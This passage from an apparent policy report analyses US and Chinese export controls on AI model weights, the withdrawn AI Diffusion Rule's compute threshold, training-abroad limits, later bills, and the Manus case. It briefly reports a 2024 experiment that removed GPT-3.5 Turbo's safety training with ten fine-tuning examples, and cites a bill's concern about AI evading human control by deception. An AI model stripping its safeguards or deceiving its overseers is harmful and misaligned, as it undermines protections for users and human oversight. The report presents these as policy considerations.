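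On a plain reading, however, ByteDance needed a licence to send its American business each substantially new version of code that engineers wrote in Beijing after that date. Yet TikTok kept running in the United States, apart from a brief shutdown in January 2025. ByteDance may have held licences that it never announced, or the ministry may not have enforced the rule against routine work inside the company.

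Ballou's filing alleges that TikTok's American and global operations still share machine-learning models, software systems and personnel after the deal. The former employee is in a position to know, but no court has tested the claim. The allegation is also only indirect evidence about exports from China, since some of TikTok's global staff work elsewhere.

The joint venture is a useful precedent for a developer with an unfinished training run. With Beijing's consent, an American company is now continuing to train an algorithm that Chinese engineers developed and China restricts, using servers in the United States. The training could evidently move once the two governments had agreed on who would own the result. The State Council's regulations have no equivalent of the American rule on reexports, so if the venture sent its retrained version to a third country, any restriction would probably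 have to come from ByteDance's contract.

To avoid the procedure, a developer would have to move its people and code out of China before the ministries listed the technology, and then do all further work abroad. Even that may not be enough, since in 2026 Chinese authorities reversed the sale of Manus, an AI start-up that had already moved to Singapore.

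## The US control on closed model weights, January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first US control on the weights of general-purpose AI models. It was published in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule added ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, to the control list. It also set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. The rule used a numerical threshold for model weights, whereas China's technology catalogue describes each restricted technology in words and leaves officials to judge what fits.

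The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, and the Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal just before then. BIS never enforced 4E091 and deleted it in November 2026. Even so, no other published US rule has set out in such detail when a developer may take a large closed model abroad and where it may train one.

### Why BIS chose the weights

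A rival who steals a model's architecture and code still cannot use the model without its trained weights, and producing new weights would take thousands of advanced chips running for months. BIS concluded that controlling both weights and chips could keep the strongest models from hostile governments and terrorists even if everything else leaked. It also feared that someone with the weights could remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping to build a weapon. Anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers, so a single theft could put a model permanently beyond US control.

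BIS used the number of training operations to measure a model's capability. It argued that, for a given architecture, performance generally rises with computation, though it promised to consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below it were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little.

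According to *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, BIS believed that no existing model met the definition. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the threshold at roughly double the training operations of the most advanced models of the time.

### Counting to 10^26

The entry covered a model's "parameters", meaning any value it learns in training. A checkpoint also holds the training algorithm's working memory. It is unclear whether that counts as "learned", but the entry would cover the file either way because it also contains the weights. The entry did not cover training code, architecture, data or the engineers' know-how, which a developer could still send abroad under the older rules, usually without a licence.

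An exporter had to count every operation in the original training and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, which usually uses a smaller set of examples. Collecting and filtering the data did not count. BIS gave the example of a single network layer that connects I inputs to O outputs and so has N = I × O weights. Running one piece of data through the layer takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working backwards to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Each piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and D pieces take 6ND. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so their true count is well below six times the total number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens.

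BIS anticipated that a developer might keep a model's operation count down by training it on text generated by another large model. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished text from a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate that text. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations used to train that model.

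Suppose a laboratory trains a small model with 4 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of them on text generated by a larger closed model of its own, which took 7 × 10^25 operations to train. Neither model reaches the threshold by itself. But the small model's official count is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so 4E091 covers its weights but not the larger model's.

In its notes to the entry, BIS did not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then trains on the ones that score well. Since BIS treated different checkpoints of a model as the same source of data, an exporter would probably have had to count the operations spent generating the answers too. These operations can be a large part of the total in a long reinforcement-learning phase.

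### Open models and a threshold that could only rise

The entry did not cover open weights, whatever their size. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open release, such as those to small research groups studying model safety and small companies building products like translation tools, outweighed the risks for the time being. WilmerHale points out that the exclusion depended on the licence terms, because BIS counts weights as published only if people may pass them on freely.

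A company can also download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left such a model uncontrolled if the extra training was small enough. The legally binding text of the entry, in the Federal Register, set the limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent, and National Law Review gives the same figures. BIS's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10^25 or 25 per cent, and WilmerHale gives 10^25 or 10 per cent, whichever is higher. WilmerHale may have worked from the version that BIS posted before publication. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* said that the Federal Register text would prevail if the two differed.

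The 25 per cent referred to a benchmark figure that BIS defined in a separate note. This figure was the number of operations needed to match the most capable published model using the most efficient published training methods, with capability measured by a combination of widely used tests. The control did not cover closed models trained with fewer operations than this figure, so the threshold was in effect 10^26 or the benchmark figure, whichever was higher.

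If a developer anywhere in the world released an open model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the US threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26. An American company could then export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations without a licence under 4E091. The allowance for closed versions of open models would also rise, to 7.5 × 10^25. The threshold could only rise, because BIS added that the benchmark figure should not fall when training methods improved, so that exporters could rely on it.

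BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a stronger one was free to download. That is sensible, but it gave foreign developers influence over an American control. A strong enough open release from a Chinese company such as Moonshot AI would have loosened the rule for every developer in the United States.

The test also compared the number of operations used in training rather than the models' abilities. BIS's introduction described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. But the entry itself would have excluded from control a closed model that outperformed every open model, as long as its developer had used secret methods efficient enough to stay under the benchmark figure. An inefficiently trained closed model could remain under control even if it performed worse than every open model.

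To determine the benchmark figure, exporters could rely on guidance from BIS or, if one existed, a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise they could ask BIS to classify the model. National Law Review suggested that companies might dread having to classify models themselves. For a developer with idle chips abroad, waiting for BIS to classify a model could have cost nearly as much as waiting for a licence.

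*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the control "largely symbolic". This is a fair criticism of BIS's larger aim, since an adversary could always use the best open model. It is less convincing for a company that wants to move a training run abroad and keep its weights secret, because the licence requirement would have applied in full until open models caught up with the company's own.

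### Who needed a licence

BIS required a licence to export 4E091 weights to any country, but removed much of the requirement for companies from the United States and a list of 18 allies. Twelve of the allies were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Several NATO members, such as Poland, Portugal and Greece, were not on the list.

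If the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the listed countries, BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. An Indian company's laboratory in London would have faced the same presumption as its head office in Bangalore. BIS said it wanted to scrutinise every case because it considered the harm from even one leak to be extreme.

Most American developers would have relied on licence exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only exception available for weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) let an exporter send weights without a licence to a company headquartered in a listed country. The receiving site could be anywhere except Macau or a D:5 country, so an American developer could send weights to its own data centre in Brazil or Kenya.

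The receiving site also had to meet three sets of security standards, with a later compliance date of 15 January 2026. WilmerHale read these standards as applying only to sites outside the listed countries. But the text of the exception seems to apply them to weights everywhere, so a site in Britain would have had to meet them too.

The standards were demanding:

- An accredited outside assessor had to certify the data centre every year against the government's strictest baseline for unclassified cloud services. The server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
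- The weights had to be on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, that connection had to be a narrow interface built for a purpose such as answering queries.
- The operator had to vet its staff and refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country.

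The six-month test was demanding. The weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up 5.6 terabytes, which a connection running at about 355 kilobytes a second, slower than most home broadband, could transfer in six months. On a strict reading, the ordinary links engineers use to copy checkpoints would have failed the test. A developer that had lawfully moved its model into a site that met the test might have had trouble moving it out again.

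### Weights trained abroad on American chips

BIS also introduced a new foreign direct product rule, which largely prevented developers from avoiding these controls by training outside the United States from the start. The rule treated a data centre as a "plant" and its chips and servers as the plant's "major components". If those components were listed under the advanced-chip entries of the control list and subject to the EAR, any 4E091 weights produced in the data centre were also subject to the EAR, regardless of destination.

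The control applied to foreign companies as much as American ones. A French developer that trained a closed model above the threshold in France, on chips made in Taiwan with American design software, would have needed US permission to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. BIS would have reviewed the request with a presumption of denial. It justified covering foreign companies partly by asserting that nobody could train a model above 10^26 operations without advanced chips. It had also found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology.

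The French company also could not remove the weights from the control by later fine-tuning them on chips from another source or compressing them into a smaller file, because BIS wrote both cases into the rule. The company could still avoid the control by staying below the threshold, publishing the weights, or doing the whole training run on chips that were not subject to the EAR. In early 2025, few developers outside China had a realistic supply of such chips.

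### The warning to cloud companies

Under BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 to 2014, a company that rents out computing power is not the exporter of its customers' files. The AI Diffusion Rule did not withdraw those opinions, but it made cloud companies responsible for asking questions. BIS added a "red flag" to its compliance guidance, which lists warning signs that an exporter should not ignore. The new red flag applied to any cloud company that helped train a 4E091 model for a customer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed countries.

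BIS gave the example of a foreign company's US subsidiary that rents chips in an American data centre and receives the finished weights there. No export has taken place at that point, but the subsidiary could send the weights to its parent within hours. BIS wanted the cloud company to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. If the weights then left the country without a licence, BIS would regard the cloud company as having "aided and abetted" the violation.

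WilmerHale notes that this offence carries strict liability, so BIS would not have to prove that the cloud company intended anything wrong. The firm expected that cloud companies would have to make more rigorous compliance commitments. To buy large numbers of advanced chips without a licence, cloud companies in the listed countries also had to certify that they would not rent the chips to companies from outside the list for training 4E091 models.

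### Staff of every nationality

Because BIS classified the weights as technology, the deemed-export rule would normally have required a licence before a Chinese or Indian engineer in California could access them. BIS avoided this with an exclusion for "permanent regular employees" of companies that had their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the listed countries. The exclusion also covered deemed reexports, so it applied at foreign sites too.

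The exclusion made the rule workable for American developers, many of whose leading researchers are foreign citizens. It did not clearly extend to interns or visiting academics, and it did not cover the staff of a partner company from outside the list. Like the 2022 exclusion for chip technology, it did not allow employees to take the weights to their home countries.

### Limits on training abroad

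BIS relied on its power over chips to prevent training abroad, which the control on weights did not do. A company that wanted to install large numbers of chips outside the listed countries could apply to become a "validated end user", which let it receive them without a separate licence each time. In return, it had to accept conditions, including one specifically on training.

A validated company needed BIS's permission to train a 4E091 model "in whole or in part" outside the listed countries, or to rent out its computers for such training to a company from outside the list. The condition also bound the company's parents and subsidiaries. It allowed fine-tuning that used up to 25 per cent of the operations in the model's original training, and it did not restrict answering users' queries. BIS was willing to let American models serve customers from data centres in the Gulf or India, but it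 wanted the largest training runs to stay in the United States and the listed allies. The conditions set no criteria for deciding requests for permission and no deadline for an answer.

BIS also capped how much computing power a company could place abroad. For a company validated to build data centres worldwide, the limits were shares of all the advanced chips that it and its parents and subsidiaries owned, weighted by performance. Assuming one million identical chips, an American company would have faced these limits:

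| Location | Maximum share | Maximum number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| All countries outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| All countries outside the listed group | 25% | 250,000 |
| Any single country outside the listed group | 7% | 70,000 |

Because the limits overlap, a company that put 250,000 chips in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, India and Brazil could place only another 250,000 in Britain, Norway and the other listed allies. Because of the 7 per cent limit, it would also have had to spread the first 250,000 across at least four unlisted countries.

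A well-run Nvidia H100, a common training chip of that period, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 70,000 of them could complete a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in about 83 days. The 7 per cent cap would therefore not have kept a run of that size out of the Gulf. The condition on training was meant to do that, but it depended on BIS finding out what a company was doing with its chips. BIS required reports twice a year on the number, type and location of the chips, but not on the work they did. It could also inspect a company's records.

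### A half-finished run in three destinations

Suppose the whole rule, including the security standards, had come into force. A US developer with validated status and one million chips has completed 45 per cent of a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to continue it at its own site in Britain, the UAE or China.

At this point, training has used 9 × 10^25 operations. BIS defined the entry by the operations already used in training, not the number planned, so on a plain reading 4E091 does not yet cover the checkpoint. The developer could export it to any of the three countries without a licence under that entry, though the older rules on military uses and listed organisations would still apply. If the full run takes 90 days, training will reach 10^26 operations in another four and a half days, and the weights will then become a controlled item.

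Counting text written by other models could change the answer. If more than 10 per cent of the training so far used unpublished text from the developer's previous closed model, and that model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, the official count is already above 1.1 × 10^26. The developer's lawyers would need the full history of the training data before the upload started.

**Britain.** The move is straightforward. The weights become a controlled item when the run passes 10^26 operations at the British site, but no export takes place at that moment, so the developer needs no licence. Because the chips are subject to the EAR, the finished weights are too, and sending a copy to Norway would be a reexport. Exception AIA would cover it if the Norwegian site met the security standards. The exception would also have covered the original move if the developer had waited until after the halfway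 point. The site's permanent employees could work with the weights whatever their nationality. The main delay would come from certifying the building rather than getting permission to export the weights.

**The UAE** is neither on the list of allies nor in D:5, so exception AIA would let an American company store the checkpoint, or even the finished weights, at a secure site there. But a validated company would need BIS's permission to continue the run there, because that would be training a 4E091 model "in part" outside the listed countries. The remaining 55 per cent of the run is far too much to count as fine-tuning.

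The developer might have tried moving the run abroad later. If it had completed 1.6 × 10^26 operations in the United States, the allowance for fine-tuning would have been 25 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^25, exactly the remainder of the run. It could then have finished the last fifth in the UAE if BIS accepted the end of an ordinary training run as fine-tuning. BIS did not define fine-tuning, and it would have had good reason to object.

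A new site would also take time to equip, because the developer had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips arrived there. The developer's own permanent staff could work on the model, but engineers from an Emirati partner would need a licence, with a presumption of denial. The developer could have given up validated status and applied for individual chip licences, with a presumption of approval for an American company. The condition on training would then not have applied automatically, though BIS could have written it into each licence.

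The gap in the threshold is most striking for China, since the 45 per cent checkpoint could go there without a 4E091 licence. The shortage of chips would have stopped the move. BIS applied a presumption of denial to advanced chips for any site in China, and the condition on training applied there as it did in the UAE. A developer without validated status could have tried to finish the run on Chinese chips. It is unclear whether the finished weights would then have been subject to US control. The foreign direct product rule depended on the use of chips subject to the EAR, but BIS could have argued that a model nearly half trained in the United States was still of US origin.

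After the halfway point, the developer would have needed a licence for China, and exception AIA was not available. BIS's regulatory text based the presumption of denial on where the recipient was headquartered, so, read literally, it did not cover an American company's own site in Shanghai. BIS's introduction based the presumption on the destination instead. BIS would have been very unlikely to approve the application under either version. The exclusion for employees would not have helped, because it applied to releases to foreign staff, not to sending the file to China.

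The control's effect depended heavily on when a developer exported its weights. A developer that foresaw trouble could have sent a checkpoint abroad every week until its training compute approached 10^26 operations, without applying for a license or notifying BIS. The latest copy would always have preserved nearly all the training done so far. Whether anyone could use that copy would still have depended on the controls on chips and on training.

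### The threshold against the models of 2026

The threshold would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of these models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that many used far fewer and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure.

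In *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Anthropic therefore did not reach that figure by leaving out reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of training.

If 4E091 had still been in force, Anthropic probably would not have needed a licence under it to export most of that year's models. The condition on training abroad used the same definition, so it would not have applied to those models either. A developer could have moved a training run for such a model to the UAE at any stage, subject only to the limits on chips.

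McCandlish said only "most", and the exceptions may be the models that matter most. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest lines, having used more than 10^26. This is his guess, and Anthropic has not published a figure for each model. Anthropic's count may also differ from the one BIS would have made. If a smaller Claude model was trained on text generated by a larger one, BIS's method could have added the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total and put it over the threshold.

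Even so, the disclosure undermines the assumption behind the threshold. BIS had tied capability to the number of operations for a fixed architecture, but developers kept finding ways to get more capability from each operation. backslashN similarly concludes that, under proposed international agreements to monitor computing power, a developer might reach dangerous capabilities on clusters too small to attract attention.

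BIS could have responded by lowering the threshold, but its own exclusion would have limited the effect. Even with a threshold of 10^25, every closed model below the benchmark figure for the best open model could still have been exported freely. As open models improved, that figure would have become the real threshold, and BIS had promised not to reduce it when training became more efficient. To control an efficiently trained closed model, BIS would have had to rewrite the exclusion to compare the models' capabilities.

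Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses pretraining loss as one possible measure of capability in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It is a more direct measure of capability than a count of operations, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. But it does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. An exporter could take a model with an unremarkable pretraining loss and train it further to write software or find security flaws, and a control based on loss alone would not account for the added capability.

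## The rule is withdrawn, May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to formalize the withdrawal in a regulation and later issue a replacement rule, but set no date for either.

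BIS did not mention model weights in the announcement. In *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted the omission and could not tell whether BIS had abandoned the control on weights or would bring it back in another form.

### An entry that stayed on the books

An agency has to publish a notice in the Federal Register to amend a federal regulation; a press release isn't enough. BIS took 18 months to publish the notice that deleted ECCN 4E091, and the entry stayed on the control list until then. But Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* advised companies that, for compliance purposes, the entry had "effectively been removed".

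This left a small legal risk. A developer that sold closed weights above the threshold to an Indian company in the summer of 2025 would still have needed a licence under the text of the regulations, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring an export case. A court would probably not punish a company for relying on a public instruction from the head of BIS. But Kessler or a successor could have revived the control for future exports by reversing that instruction, without drafting a new rule.

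### The dispute over controlling weights

The case for the control is that weights hold most of the value of a training run and nobody can recall a stolen copy, so it matters a great deal where the file is kept. The law firm King & Spalding quotes BIS's aim that the most advanced US models be stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions". In January 2025, BIS presented this as an offer of access, in which foreign companies that accepted the security measures would get both the models and the chips. Anthropic publicly supported the rule in April 2025 and asked BIS to strengthen parts of it.

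The Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, like the Biden administration, supported controlling AI models. Its *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) warned that a leading American company could sell its most powerful system to China "without having to even apply for a license", and said that BIS lacked clear legal authority to stop such a sale. BIS evidently disagreed, because it created 4E091 under the existing statute eight months later.

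Most of the companies that opposed the rule were concerned about chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in January 2025 that the rule would weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft argued the following month that countries not on the list of allies would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected to the restrictions on the 17 of the European Union's 27 members that were not on the list. According to the law firm Steptoe, several prominent AI developers opposed the rule and others supported it.

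The complaint about allies also applied to weights. A Polish bank that wanted to run an American closed model on its own servers would have faced a presumption of denial, but it could have downloaded a Chinese open model immediately. Supporters of the rule could reply that the bank did not need the weights, because it could have queried the model over the internet or from a secure data centre that an American company ran in Poland. That is a reasonable answer for many businesses, though it leaves them dependent on a foreign supplier.

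Advocates of open models make a broader objection. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that one country's restrictions are unlikely to stop the spread of files that anyone can copy across a border. It cites DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese company released openly in January 2025 despite US chip controls. It also predicts that users will move to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative. Much of its evidence concerns hardware, such as the case of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that people evade chip controls, but it is weaker evidence about closed weights, which a developer can keep on a few guarded machines. 4E091 covered closed weights and did not cover open ones.

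The essay has a better argument about safeguards. It cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to remove the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. Guarding the weights therefore doesn't stop misuse if the developer sells this kind of access to strangers. Still, a developer can monitor or shut down a fine-tuning service, which it can't do with a stolen copy.

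The critics were more persuasive than the supporters about the list of favoured countries but less persuasive about security. BIS could have relaxed the licensing rules for allied companies while still requiring American developers to protect weights stored abroad. Instead it stopped enforcing both and never explained why it dropped the security standards.

### Training models for Chinese companies

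On the day of the withdrawal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warned companies about helping Chinese developers train models. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) covers training "for or on behalf of" parties headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are. It is guidance on existing end-use controls, not a new regulation. BIS was concerned that access to advanced chips for training could help a military-intelligence service or a weapons-of-mass-destruction programme.

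An exporter may need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data-centre operator that will use them for such training, and so may anyone who transfers chips already in place to a new user or use for that purpose. A "U.S. person" may also need one to provide support, or perform any contract, service or employment, that may assist the training. In each case the requirement depends on "knowledge" that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Awareness of a high probability again counts as knowledge.

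Morrison Foerster breaks the assessment into two steps. A company first asks whether its chips or services will help train a model for a customer based in China or another D:5 country. If they will, it has a red flag and must investigate. It then asks whether it knows of a forbidden use. Ordinary commercial training for a Chinese company therefore did not need a licence under the statement, although Morrison Foerster warns that ignoring the red flag could be enough for BIS to bring a case.

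Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents American chips to a Chinese company that is training a shopping assistant. Nobody needs a licence under these controls. If the company is instead training a model to analyse intercepted messages for a military-intelligence service, an American supplier needs a licence to ship the chips if it knows about that use. An American engineer at the data centre also needs a licence to keep the training run going.

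The Malaysian operator's position is less clear, because the policy statement "updates" BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing but doesn't specify whether renting out a chip now counts as transferring it. An American cloud company has a weaker argument, because it is a US person and its service can count as support. BIS also said it might put foreign operators on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if they had broken no rule. Being listed would cut them off from new American chips.

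BIS expected suppliers to do additional checks on data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips, according to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Advanced Computing*. Ten megawatts can power roughly 7,000 Nvidia H100s, which would need more than a year to perform 10^26 operations. The checks therefore covered even sites much smaller than those that train the largest models.

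The policy statement had little effect on an American developer training its own model abroad. Separate guidance on Huawei's chips was more likely to restrict it. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), BIS presumes that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were made in violation of US export controls. Using them without authorisation anywhere in the world can also be a violation, except to test what a chip can do. A developer that could not get Nvidia chips into Shanghai therefore couldn't finish its training run on Huawei's without risking a violation.

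### What a developer could take abroad

From May 2025 a US developer could, in practice, send closed weights of any size to most countries, including China, without a licence. The older prohibitions still barred sending them to an embargoed country such as Iran, to an organisation on the Entity List or for certain military uses. But the developer could sell the weights to an ordinary Chinese company, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had warned about a year earlier. It could also store them in any rented server hall, because BIS was no longer enforcing the security standards.

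Training code and data could still go abroad, usually without a licence. Staff could also go abroad to work on the training run and explain unlisted methods to foreign colleagues. At home, the laboratory no longer had to worry about whether interns and visiting researchers fell outside the exclusion for permanent employees. The main limit on people was the control on US persons, which covers both citizens and permanent residents and applies to them abroad. A Chinese engineer who gets a green card is no longer subject to the deemed-export rule, but she may then need a licence to help train a model for a company in Beijing if she knows that the model will serve military intelligence.

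Chip controls again became the main constraint. Baker McKenzie explains that the older licence requirements continued for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country. Britain, Norway and Brazil were outside those groups, so an American company could equip a site there without a licence. The United Arab Emirates is in D:4, so chips for a site there required a licence.

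The withdrawal would have made all three destinations simpler for the developer with a half-finished run of 2 × 10^26 operations. It could continue in Britain as soon as the site was ready. In the UAE it still needed a licence for any new chips, but it no longer needed BIS's permission to train unless BIS made that a condition of the chip licence. It could send the checkpoint to China before or after reaching 10^26 operations, but it would find almost no lawful chips there to run it on.

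### Promoting American AI abroad

The Trump administration wanted some of this computing power to go overseas. The withdrawal coincided with the president's visit to the UAE, where the two governments announced a partnership to build a five-gigawatt AI campus. According to media reports that Morrison Foerster cites, the project would involve exporting hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Under the old 7 per cent limit, a single company would have had to own nearly 2.9 million chips in total to put 200,000 there.

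In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme promoting exports of complete AI packages of chips, data-centre equipment and models. Because the department was asking companies to export their models, it had little reason to rush out a new control on weights. It kept its leverage through chip licences, which it could grant project by project and on its own conditions.

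### Bills in Congress

The bill that would have most restricted a move abroad predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Representative Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *ENFORCE Act* (2024) with two Democrats and another Republican. It would have let the president require a licence to export "covered" AI systems, expressly including their weights.

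The bill defined these systems by what they could do, with no threshold for training operations. Its examples were making it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards, and so did one that could "reasonably be expected" to show such abilities. That wording might have covered a checkpoint from an unfinished training run, or an efficiently trained model that needed fewer than 10^26 operations.

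The bill would also have let the president require licences for Americans "wherever located" who helped to design or develop a covered system. A developer could then not have avoided the control by leaving its weights at home and sending its engineers abroad to build the model again. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to its *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). LegiScan's *US HB8315* lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In 2026 McCaul was promoting a different bill, on how BIS reviews licences. The Office of Congressman Michael McCaul's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026) says the new bill would enforce a presumption of denial for sensitive technology.

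Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are not allowed to buy. The House voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a narrower version in December 2025. The texts of the two versions, the U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* as the House passed it and the U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) in the Senate, differ in ways that matter to a developer:

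| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Connection | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure, used from outside the United States |
| Risk from the use | "Could pose" a serious risk | "Has demonstrated" a serious risk |
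| Expiry | None | After ten years |

Under the House version, BIS could in principle require a licence for a Norwegian employee in Oslo to log in to a training run in Texas, if the Commerce Secretary found a serious enough risk. That version could also cover the weights, because unlisted items are still under US jurisdiction. The Senate version could not cover weights unless BIS put them back on the control list, and it would not affect the Norwegian employee.

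The House definition also includes access on a "negligent" basis, so a careless cloud company might face a civil penalty, though the bill doesn't change the intent required for a crime. The think tank IAPS objects in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow because it covers services that rent out basic computing capacity. A company that trained a model to order for a Chinese customer might argue that it was selling a different service.

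The House bill made no progress in the Senate between 13 January and June 2026, according to CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act*. That June its sponsor, Mike Lawler, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). McCormick and Wyden had tried the same with the previous year's defence bill. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) organised a coalition letter asking Congress to include AI export controls in the new defence bill, arguing that China was narrowing the American lead through smuggled chips and remote access, among other means.

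Later in June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That November, the department restricted China's remote access through a regulation that Kurland (2026) discusses in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. The Remote Access Security Act would now probably matter most for protecting that regulation if a cloud company argued in court that the 2018 statute gives BIS no power over rented computers.

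## China reverses the sale of Manus, January to April 2026

In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the reversal of Manus's sale to Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Manus had moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore nine months earlier. China's technology catalogue named neither large language models nor AI agents, and the United States had not enforced a control on closed weights since May 2025, so on paper an AI company could leave either country fairly easily.

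### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

The company makes Manus, an AI agent that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, such as screening a batch of CVs. Xiao Hong founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in 2022, and its engineers built the early version of Manus, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by a Chinese disputes lawyer in Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. A related company in Singapore already existed when Manus launched in March 2025.

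That spring the American venture-capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, which prompted an inquiry by the US Treasury. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), US rules have restricted American investment in Chinese AI firms since January 2025, so investors ask founders to close their Chinese entities, move their staff and stop serving Chinese customers.

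In June and July 2025, Manus cut its mainland team from more than 120 people to about 40, moved those 40 to Singapore, and blocked visitors in China from its website, Asia Times reported. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reported that the sale had already closed for around $2 billion, though the parties never published a price. According to Fortune (2025), Meta promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would stop operating in China.

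### The review and the order

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would work with other departments to assess the acquisition under the laws on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfer and cross-border mergers. It did not accuse anyone of breaking those laws.

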